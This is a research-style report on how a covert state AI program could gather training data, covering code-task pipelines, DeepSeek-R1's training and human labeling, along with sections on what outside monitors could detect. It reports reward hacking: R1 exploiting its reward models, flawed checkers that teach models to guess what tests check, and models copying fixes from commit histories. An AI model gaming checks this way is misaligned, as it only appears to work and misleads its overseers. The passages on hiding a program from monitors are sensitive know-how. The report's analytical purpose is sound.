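China's National Data Administration, created in 2023, promotes what it calls high-quality datasets for AI across industries and ministries. Its head, Liu Liehong, said in August 2025 that China had built more than 35,000 of them by the end of June, totaling more than 400 petabytes. That is more than 6,000 times the size of FineWeb. If it were all text, it would be about 100 quadrillion tokens, roughly 200 times the median estimate by Villalobos and colleagues for the whole indexed web, so most of it must be images, video, sensor readings and other bulky files. The total is an official count of what ministries and companies have reported, and it doesn't measure how useful the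 data is for training a model.

### What specialist data is worth

Published experiments show gains from private data, mostly on narrow tasks. *ChipNeMo* (Liu, Ene and colleagues at Nvidia, 2023) continued the pretraining of open-weight Llama 2 models on about 24 billion tokens, nearly all from Nvidia's internal chip-design documents and code. The adapted models did as well on chip-design tasks as general models up to five times larger. The 70-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design software. By the formula C = 6ND, its extra pretraining took about 10²² operations, which the secret program's hidden chips could do in about a minute, so the hard part for anyone outside Nvidia would be getting the documents.

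*A large language model for electronic health records* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of 8.9 billion parameters trained on about 90 billion words, 82 billion of them from clinical notes at the University of Florida's hospitals. Compared with earlier clinical models, accuracy rose by 9.6 percent on a test of drawing inferences from clinical text and by 9.5 percent on medical question answering. But those earlier models were many times smaller, so the gain comes from size as well as data.

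A large general model can also overtake a specialized one. Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model, BloombergGPT, on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and a similar amount of general text. It beat the open models of early 2023 on financial tasks. Later that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues) compared it with GPT-4, which had no special financial training. On questions requiring calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 percent right and BloombergGPT 43 percent. Most of Bloomberg's text came from public sources such as news and company filings, so GPT-4 may have seen much of the same material. Nvidia's internal documents had no public equivalent, which probably explains why they helped more.

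All three experiments used models that are now far behind the frontier, so the size of the gains may not carry over. A newer experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), tested the reverse case by filtering text on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models ended up with little knowledge of the subject and kept their other abilities. Further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text did not fully restore the knowledge, but the filtered models could still use such information when it was given to them. This suggests that a small specialist share of a corpus can supply a model's knowledge of a whole field, and that a program which obtains the documents late can recover part of the benefit by giving the model access to them while it works.

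### Whether a state is better placed than a company

A state can order hospitals, ministries and state-owned companies to hand over data that a private developer would have to negotiate for. Only a government can lawfully train on classified weapons research.

These advantages are smaller than they look. Agencies store records in incompatible formats and often guard them from one another. Secrecy rules divide weapons research into compartments so that few people see the whole. A model trained on several compartments would combine them, so officials would have reason to resist. Some of the most valuable industrial data is held abroad. TSMC in Taiwan has the best records of advanced chip manufacturing, and ASML in the Netherlands has the best records of the machines that print the chips. A state without such companies has no one it can compel to supply equivalent data.

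Which records are most useful also depends on the program's aim. Clinical notes would help a model with medicine, and weapons records would help it with weapons, but a program that wants AI systems capable of improving their successors needs a model that is good at AI research. The most relevant private records for that are AI companies' code, experiment logs and internal discussions. A state with leading AI companies on its territory could demand these records, which would put it in a much stronger position than a state with only hospitals and archives.

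Collecting domestic records does not alert foreign websites, booksellers or rival companies. The officials and technicians who find, clean and transfer the files might reveal it, but monitors would struggle to interpret their reports, because programs like China's give ministries an ordinary reason to assemble the same data. An official who passes hospital records to a national dataset office may not know which model the records will train.

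## Code: training tasks built from public repositories

Programmers publish so much code that a secret project could get most of the code it needs for pretraining from free downloads. BigCode, an open research collaboration, built its corpus The Stack v2 mostly from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. According to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), the raw collection was 67.5 terabytes, and cleaning and filtering cut it to about 3 terabytes, or more than 900 billion tokens. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) puts the corpus at over 3 billion files in more than 600 programming and markup languages.

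Those 900 billion tokens would make up about 1.4 percent of a 66-trillion-token corpus. A secret program could probably keep more of the raw collection than BigCode did. BigCode removes code when the developers who wrote it ask (described in the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications*, 2025), and a secret program would have no reason to honor those requests.

Developers now train models to find a bug in a large program, change several files and check that nothing else broke, because predicting the next token of finished code does not teach this. In the training tasks, an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) changes a real codebase, and tests determine whether it succeeded. These tasks are much harder to get than raw code.

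### How SWE-smith plants bugs

Most public projects keep their code in repositories on the website GitHub, which also store the history of every change. A contributor proposes a change in a pull request, which often fixes a bug that someone reported in an "issue". A pull request like this can become a training task if it includes tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code. The issue describes the problem, and the tests check the solution automatically. But few pull requests have both an issue and such tests, and someone has to get each old version of the software running.

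In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this work by setting up one working copy of each project and then adding bugs to it. They had an agent install popular Python packages and run their tests, and a researcher then spent about eight minutes per project checking the result. They kept a project if more than 80 percent of its existing tests passed.

The team created bugs in four ways. A language model rewrote single functions, sometimes with instructions to add a mistake and sometimes from the function's description alone. A script made mechanical changes, such as deleting a condition or swapping an operator. A language model also undid old pull requests, which brought back the bugs they had fixed. The team then combined several bugs from the same part of a project to make harder tasks.

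They ran the project's tests on each broken version and kept it only if at least one previously passing test failed. About half of the candidates met this condition. A language model wrote a bug report for an agent to work from. The agent solves the task by making the failing tests pass again without breaking others.

This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects for $1,360, or less than three cents per task, and took one researcher about 20 hours. The tasks take up 295 gigabytes, because tasks from the same project share an environment. The team estimates that the older method, with a separate environment for each task, would need 50 to 150 terabytes.

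The team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 8,686 of the tasks, and 36 percent of its 17,906 attempts succeeded. They then trained Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,016 of the successful attempts. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in Python projects, rose from 6.8 to 40.2 percent. Claude scored 58.2 percent with the same agent software.

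The researchers used the tests only to choose which of Claude's solutions to copy, so much of the gain came from Claude. Claude's attempts probably also cost more than the tasks. The team capped each attempt at $2, so the total could have reached about $36,000.

### Larger pipelines in 2026

In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, went back to real pull requests and automated the setup. They collected 33.3 million pull requests from 2021 to 2025 and filtered them to about a million. For each one, an agent installed the software and wrote a short script that had to fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code. The agent could switch between the two versions and correct its own mistakes. It succeeded on about three quarters of the pull requests, and after some additions the team had 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories.

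Reinforcement learning on these tasks raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench from about 32 to 42 percent. The model learned from its own attempts rather than from a stronger model's solutions, so the method would also suit a secret program that wants to surpass foreign models.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, also used agents to write missing tests, and turned 6 million pull requests into 100,000 Python tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, solved some of them. Training another 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 71,498 successful attempts raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 22 to 64 percent, so a program could get a large gain without access to a closed foreign model.

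Zhao and colleagues also ran the same training process on SWE-smith's tasks and got 54.6 percent. They conclude that models learn more from real bugs than from planted ones. But training on SWE-Gym, an older set of about 2,400 real tasks, gave almost the same result as SWE-smith, 54.8 percent. With five attempts per task, SWE-Gym could have supplied at most about 12,000 solutions, so the comparison doesn't separate the quality of the tasks from the quantity of training data.

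OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had been trained on its problems (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). All these scores are therefore less reliable, but the gains are more trustworthy than the absolute scores because Yang's and Zhao's teams both kept the benchmark's projects out of their own tasks.

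Most pull requests still don't make usable tasks. *SWE-Next* (2026) describes a smaller pipeline that kept only pull requests that made more tests pass and broke none.

| Pipeline | Starting material | Tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | planted bugs in 128 projects | 50,137 | about half |
| *SWE-Next* | 102,582 candidate changes | 2,308 | 2.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 | 1.7% |
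| Chen and colleagues | 33.3 million pull requests | 807,693 | 2.4% |

The three teams that used real changes counted their starting material differently, but each kept about 2 percent. Better agents reduce part of this loss. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) says that the coding model's developers raised the share of environments that built successfully from 16.5 to 57.2 percent and now have over 100,000 environments in 12 languages.

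### Whether a secret program would have enough

Compute sets a rough limit on how many tasks a program can use. Mechanize, a company that makes training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain report this estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter, in an article for which they interviewed 18 people in the industry. If an H100 costs $2 an hour, that is 1,200 chip-hours per task. A program that used a tenth of its 500,000 H100-equivalents for this training for 100 days could train on about 100,000 tasks.

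It could also download the tasks from *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), which released 32,079 in 20 languages and more than 120,000 others with less preparation. Adding SWE-smith and the set from Zhao and colleagues brings the total to about 300,000, though some probably overlap.

Yet Badertdinov and colleagues say a shortage of large task collections with reliable tests is holding back reinforcement learning. Such collections are scarce partly because the tasks must be the right difficulty for the model. A model learns by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time.

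Bug fixes from public repositories are becoming too easy for the best models. The median task in Zhao and colleagues' set adds 43 lines of code across three files. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that also draws on repository histories, the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The head of Halluminate, a start-up that sells financial training environments, told Inc. Russia that environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to keep improving frontier models. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but the benchmark scores also suggest that tasks need to get harder.

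Public tasks would therefore be more useful to a program trying to catch up with the frontier than to one trying to pass it, because few long AI research tasks are available to download.

### What a flawed checker teaches

Many tasks are also broken. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro when it dropped SWE-bench Verified, then audited the replacement and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken.

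An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 of them broken. Separately, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. Nobody gave the unflagged tasks the same scrutiny, so the total number of broken tasks could be higher.

Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions left out requirements or pointed the model toward the wrong behavior. Other tests covered so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI attributes these faults to the tasks' origin in pull requests, where programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, rather than to judge every possible solution.

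Training sets built the same way probably have similar faults, but the rate is uncertain. Four doctoral students checked 100 of Zhao and colleagues' tasks and found 94 valid. Zhao's team consulted the tests when writing the task descriptions, which should prevent many of the mismatches that OpenAI found. The students may also have applied a looser standard than OpenAI did.

A broken task gives a wrong score in a benchmark, but in training it changes the model, as an example from Chen and colleagues shows. Their agent had to write a checker for a bug in a Scala program. Its script searched the source files for the code that the real fix had added, rather than running the program. The script looked correct because it failed on the buggy version and succeeded on the fixed one.

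This task's script accepts an answer that inserts the expected code but leaves a logical error elsewhere, and rejects one that fixes the bug properly in a different way. Reinforcement learning on the task therefore makes the useless answer more likely and the correct one less likely. Over many such tasks, the model learns to guess what a checker tests for instead of making software work.

Chen and colleagues added a second model to catch and reject such scripts. When they tested Claude Opus 4.5, a strong builder, on 320 pull requests, about one in twelve of the checkers that could tell buggy code from fixed code relied on such a shortcut. Models can also cheat when the test is sound. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models passed SWE-bench Pro tasks by copying the solutions from the projects' commit histories.

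Flawed checkers would hurt a secret program more than a lawful company, because the program has less compute to waste on bad tasks and no customers to complain when its model only appears to fix their software.

### What companies pay for environments

Because good tasks are hard to make, AI companies buy many of them. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000 and, rarely, $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter. An imitation of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones.

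Total spending on environments is uncertain. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. ForkLog, another news site, says that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on environments and human experts together in 2025, and $8 billion by 2030. But Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic, probably the largest buyer, spends only tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments. Wing VC invests in the field and helped fund a $40 million round for Bespoke Labs, an environment company (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

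Wing VC's estimate may be too low by now. Halluminate, which has nine employees, says it earns more than $50 million a year at its current rate and that its customers include four of the five large American developers of closed models. Those sales are in finance, which Wing VC's figure leaves out.

A state could afford these prices. At $2,000 each, 100,000 tasks would cost $200 million, less than 2 percent of the $12.5 billion that the program's chips might cost. Skilled supervision would be harder to buy. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that managing experts and checking their work is harder than finding them, and one founder said that this limits his company's revenue.

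### What monitors could see

Monitors would learn almost nothing from seeing someone copy public repositories, because programmers and AI companies do it every day. Collecting millions of pull requests is more conspicuous, but several Chinese companies have done it and published papers about it. Building the environments also requires downloading old software libraries from public servers. A secret program could avoid that traffic by taking finished tasks from a lawful company, since a set like SWE-smith fits on a single hard drive.

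Buying from a vendor leaves a contract, invoices and a customer record, all of which can leak. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, names American vendors that sell to Chinese AI companies and puts these sales at roughly half a billion dollars in total. It identifies Mercor's sale of coding environments to Alibaba from data its writers were able to access. It also cites reports that another vendor, AfterQuery, gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China. Monitors with legal powers over the vendors could learn much more than these journalists did.

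However, they would learn only that Alibaba bought coding tasks, not whether it passed them on. Barber and Denain note that vendors often don't know how customers use their products. The content of an order may reveal more than the buyer's name, because AI companies build some environments themselves partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A large order for AI research tasks would be worth investigating if the agreement restricted that work.

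A careful program would therefore build its most sensitive tasks itself. Yang and colleagues spent $160 on compute to install 128 projects automatically, or about $1.25 each. At that price, a million attempts would cost about $1.3 million, equivalent to a little over an hour of the program's chip time. ChinaTalk reports that vendors pay heavily for companies' private repositories, which contain real bugs and the engineers' fixes. A state could order its own software companies to hand theirs over.

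It would still need engineers who understand both the software and how models cheat. Lawful AI companies want the same people, and monitors might notice if some left for unnamed employers. Each engineer would also know what kind of model the tasks were for, and would therefore be a potential informant, unlike a website operator or a vendor.

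## Reasoning traces: DeepSeek-R1 and the open trace datasets

A model can learn to solve hard problems by copying reasoning traces, but people seldom write down all their working. A textbook solution gives the steps that succeeded and leaves out the false starts and checks, which a model also needs to learn. Commissioning full traces would be slow. The mathematics examples DeepSeek eventually used for training are about 6,100 tokens long on average, or some 4,600 words. If a mathematician needed a working day to write each one, all 395,285 examples would take nearly 1,600 person-years.

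DeepSeek trained R1 largely without human-written traces. The open-weight model, released in January 2025, scored about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek described the training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025), argues that human traces also limit a model's ability, because training a model to copy people does not reward it for finding better methods than theirs.

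### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, without showing it any examples of how to reason. R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had been pretrained but not post-trained.

The researchers needed questions whose answers a program could check. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, or 80,000 in all. The team left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. R1-Zero may have trained on more questions. Its training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which DeepSeek describes as 1.6 passes through the data. That would imply about 208,000 questions.

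A short instruction told the model to reason first and then answer, and to mark off the two parts. It gave no advice on how to reason. Training then repeated the same loop:

1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question.
2. A program scored each attempt. A correct answer earned a reward and a wrong one earned nothing. A second reward, with equal weight, went to attempts that kept to the required format.
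3. The training procedure compared each attempt with the other 15. If attempt *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, taken over the 16 rewards.
4. The procedure changed the parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable.

Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four are correct. The mean correctness reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

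The full objective, which DeepSeek calls group relative policy optimization, also keeps the model from changing too fast. It maximizes the average of min(ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*ᵢ) − β*D*. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of attempt *i* under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it, and the clip removes any benefit from pushing ρᵢ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. *D* measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

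The team tracked progress on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students with numerical answers. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 papers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When the researchers sampled many answers to each question and took the most common one, the score reached 86.7 percent. The model's attempts grew longer during training and used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often. Some of the gain came at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens and both the length and the scores jumped.

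The 2024 papers were already public when DeepSeek collected its pretraining data, so the model could have seen the questions. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts that overlapped with test questions, but admits this method misses paraphrases. The 2025 papers are a better test because students sat them after R1's release. The finished R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15 on them, compared with 12.0 for o1 and 3.3 for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant built on the same base model. Memorization therefore can't explain most of the improvement.

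### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well but was a poor assistant because it mixed English and Chinese in the same trace and often ignored instructions. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it again in four stages.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples. To make them, the team had R1-Zero write several traces for each question and kept those that were readable and reached the right answer. Annotators rewrote some of these in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote others to match, and people checked the results.

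The second stage was reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, with an extra reward for reasoning in the language of the question. In the third stage, the resulting model answered a large set of questions several times each, and the team kept only correct, readable answers, which gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. The team added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and similar work, some of them from V3's own post-training data. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the full set of 804,745 examples, or about 4.3 billion tokens.

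The last stage was another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning. For questions without checkable answers, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that V3 had judged, and a safety reward model on 106,000 labelled prompts. It used these reward models only in the final 400 steps, because R1 learned to exploit them when trained with them for longer. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while R1 got worse at programming contests.

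| Model | AIME 2024 | Instruction-following (IF-Eval) | Rating on Codeforces programming contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 1,444 |
| After the first examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 1,534 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 72.0% | 1,687 |
| After the 804,745 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 1,746 |
| R1 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 2,029 |

R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at AIME problems, so the examples and preference data did little to improve its mathematics. They mainly made the model usable, and training on the small first set of examples lowered its AIME score by 19 points. People edited and checked traces, but models wrote nearly all of them.

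### What the training cost

DeepSeek reports using 147,000 hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000 and the supervised examples took 5,000. At $2 an hour, the total comes to $294,000. The supervised examples account for $10,000 of that, so the 600,000 reasoning examples among them cost at most about two cents each.

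The total leaves out V3-Base, salaries and earlier experiments, some of which failed. Even so, the secret program's 500,000 H100-equivalents could supply 147,000 chip-hours in under 20 minutes. Pretraining V3-Base took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula C = 6ND, which the same chips could do in about six hours at 30 percent of full speed. The program could also skip pretraining by downloading the base model for free.

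### How few traces are enough

Developers can use a good reasoning model's traces to train other models with little compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on its 800,000 examples, and the model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024. When the team instead gave a Qwen base model of the same size more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the training took more compute and the model scored 47.0 percent.

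DeepSeek released its models but only samples of its training data, so other researchers built their own trace datasets. The smallest well-known one comes from *s1* (2025), by Muennighoff and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere. They chose 1,000 hard, varied and well-made questions from about 59,000 and collected traces for them from Gemini Flash Thinking, a Google reasoning model. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on this dataset took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

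Its AIME 2024 score rose from about 27 to 57 percent. The last few points came from adding the word "Wait" at test time when the model was about to finish, which made it continue and sometimes correct itself. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored about 16 points higher after training on 800 times as many examples. The experiments differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the first thousand traces bring much of the gain and that later ones add less. This is probably because the base model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining and mostly learned from the traces how to use what it knew.

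*OpenThoughts* (2025), by Guha, Marten and colleagues, took the opposite approach and built a large public dataset. After more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to choose questions and teachers, the team produced 1.2 million examples, with Alibaba's open-weight model QwQ-32B as the teacher. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 53 percent on AIME 2025, 51 percent on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and 54 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on some of the tests, so a program choosing a teacher could not simply pick the strongest model available.

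Developers still use far more than 1,000 traces, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3 and Zhao and colleagues did for their coding agent in 2026. Short mathematics problems probably need fewer examples than long tasks in which a model has to run commands, read the results and recover from mistakes. *s1*'s result is therefore a poor guide to how many traces a program would need to train models that do AI research.

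### A model that sets its own tasks

R1-Zero trained without reasoning traces but still needed questions. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), by a team at Tsinghua University and elsewhere, one model both invents the questions and solves them. Each question is built from a short program, an input and the program's output. The model has to work out the output, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits several examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the answer.

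The reward for inventing a task is one minus the share of attempts that solve it, or zero if no attempt does. This favors tasks that are hard but possible. Starting from a single program that returns its input, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved at both programming and mathematics without any outside questions.

The model's developers had already pretrained it on a great deal of human-written text and code. The tasks are small puzzles about short programs, whereas Alibaba's 2026 coding pipeline still drew on bugs in real software. Self-set tasks would reduce a secret program's need for question banks, but there is little sign that they can yet replace realistic tasks.

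### Whether R1 was independent

R1 is weaker evidence that a secret program could succeed if DeepSeek relied on American models to build it, as people suspected as soon as it appeared. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, but Nolan (2025) pointed out in Fortune that o1's step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival. She added that OpenAI would struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

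DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had used in response to peer reviewers' comments, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* states that V3-Base trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not add such text on purpose.

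DeepSeek also tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B. Alibaba released that model in August 2024, a month before OpenAI showed o1 to the public, so its training data could not contain o1's answers. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version and 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning without o1's answers, but this gain was far smaller than R1-Zero's, and the experiment can't show what went into V3-Base.

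*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* introduces a commentary that faults the Nature paper for a lack of transparency about its training data and for being hard to reproduce. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, a post about a later version of R1, the blogger TheZvi questioned DeepSeek's claim that it had not distilled other models.

The strongest accusation came in September 2026 from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that also covers five other companies, they say DeepSeek has run an organized distillation campaign since at least late 2024 and used the results to train V3 and R1. They call DeepSeek's published training cost for V3 misleading because it leaves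 out the cost of this data.

The agencies name 12 American models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 models came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the period the agencies give. The list therefore can't describe how DeepSeek trained the original V3 and R1.

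The list may describe later versions. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may have used "R1" and "V3" for the whole families. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the May update of R1, so it could only have contributed to a later model. A mistaken list doesn't prove the accusation false, since the agencies may have unpublished evidence. But in their section on DeepSeek, they don't give the number of requests or explain how they traced them to a particular model.

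GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two models on the list that clearly predate R1, don't write long reasoning traces. On one set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o's answers averaged 711 tokens, compared with nearly 8,800 thinking tokens for R1. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024, is not on the list. DeepSeek says it had trouble reaching o1's API from mainland China and took o1's test scores from official reports, though it could have gone through an intermediary.

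The abilities the agencies accuse DeepSeek of extracting include legal work, creative writing, question answering and agentic functions, but not mathematics or contest programming. That would fit the 200,000 general examples in the training data better than the reinforcement learning that produced R1's AIME scores. DeepSeek's denial is narrower than the accusation, because it covers the pretraining of V3-Base but not the origin of V3's post-training data, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1.

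Based on the public evidence, R1's mathematical ability probably came mainly from reinforcement learning, and American models may have contributed to its general skills. The uncertainty about the web pages matters less for a secret program, which would pretrain on the same web and get the same indirect help. Other companies' reasoning traces are still valuable. The agencies describe Chinese companies still trying to extract them from American models in late 2025, which would make little sense if reinforcement learning alone had been enough.

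### What monitors could see

Collecting the inputs to this method would attract almost no attention, because exam questions, contest problems and their answers are on public websites, in textbooks and in datasets that anyone can download. DeepSeek had to create tests for 7,655 contest problems because the websites kept theirs private, but it used one of its own models to write them.

The model then generates the traces on the program's own chips, so no foreign vendor or website is involved. The finished data is also small enough to fit on a memory stick. DeepSeek's 804,745 examples would take up about 17 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Copying a public trace dataset would reveal as little as copying a web corpus.

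The dispute over R1 shows how little outsiders can learn about a model's training data from the finished model. DeepSeek released R1 openly and published an unusually detailed account of its training. Twenty months later, American intelligence agencies and the company still disagreed about where the data came from. Monitors would have even less evidence if a state never released its model.

### Where the method stops working

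Reinforcement learning of this kind needs answers that a program can check. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that this makes it better suited to mathematics and code than to writing, where people's preferences are subjective. DeepSeek successfully used a language model as the judge when each question had a short known answer, but not for essays or other open-ended work. Guo and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability depends on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute rather than on large-scale human annotation.

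Reinforcement learning also needs a good base model. In DeepSeek's early runs, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters didn't improve meaningfully on AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves in longer answers. The method worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. Size isn't the only factor, since a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been specially trained for mathematics also improved.

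This is partly because a weak model almost never produces a success to learn from, and neither does a strong model when the questions are far beyond its ability. If a model solves a question with probability *p*, at least one of its 16 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. That is 93 percent when *p* is 15.6 percent, which was the starting score on AIME, but 15 percent when *p* is 1 percent and under 2 percent when *p* is 0.1 percent.

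A program can make up for this by running more attempts, which takes more compute. Finding one success takes about 1/*p* attempts on average, so a task the model solves once in a thousand tries needs 100 times as many attempts as one it solves once in ten. Tasks also get longer as models improve. R1-Zero used roughly half an hour to an hour and a quarter of chip time per question, depending on which count of questions is right. Mechanize's estimate implies 1,200 chip-hours per task, roughly 1,000 to 2,500 times as much.

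A secret program could therefore use a tiny share of its chips to repeat what DeepSeek did in 2025, but going beyond the best lawful models would take much more compute. AI research, the skill it would most want to improve, may also take a lot of compute to check. The automatic checker may have to train a model with a proposed training method to find out whether it works, using research compute that the program is already short of.

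## Human labels: annotation companies, cleared workforces and leaks

AI companies pay people to judge answers that can't be scored automatically, for example to say whether a legal memo is sound or a research plan is worth the chip time. A secret program would need some of these people too, and they could leak what they had seen.

### What people supply

The simplest product annotation companies sell is the preference label, a choice between two answers. Contractors also write example answers for supervised fine-tuning and problems with solutions, usually aimed at what the current model gets wrong. A newer product is the rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, which a grading model applies to each answer. In an example from ChinaTalk, vendors hire consultants and designers to write down what makes a good slide deck, and the model is then trained against those criteria.

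The reward from a rubric is the points an answer earns divided by the most it could have earned. Suppose a lawyer gives 5 points for citing the right statute and 3 for stating the deadline, and takes off 4 for inventing a case. An answer that cites the statute, omits the deadline and invents a case earns (5 − 4)/8, or about 0.13. Once the lawyer has written the rubric, the grading model can apply it to thousands of attempts.

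### How a preference label becomes a reward

Developers train a reward model on many labels so that it can score answers no person has read. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the labeling industry, credits this method with ChatGPT's humanlike fluency.

The reward model reads a request and an answer and outputs a single number, *r*. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians use to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

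P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula predicts that people will choose A 69 percent of the time. The loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the person's choice, as in pretraining. It is 0.37 if the person chose A and 1.17 if the person chose B. Training then raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the other, with a push about 2.2 times as strong if the person chose B. If nine people in ten prefer A, the difference settles near log 9, or about 2.2.

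Reinforcement learning then works much as it did for R1-Zero, with *r* in place of the automatic checker's verdict. Because *r* only estimates what people would like, a model can learn to exploit it, as R1 did.

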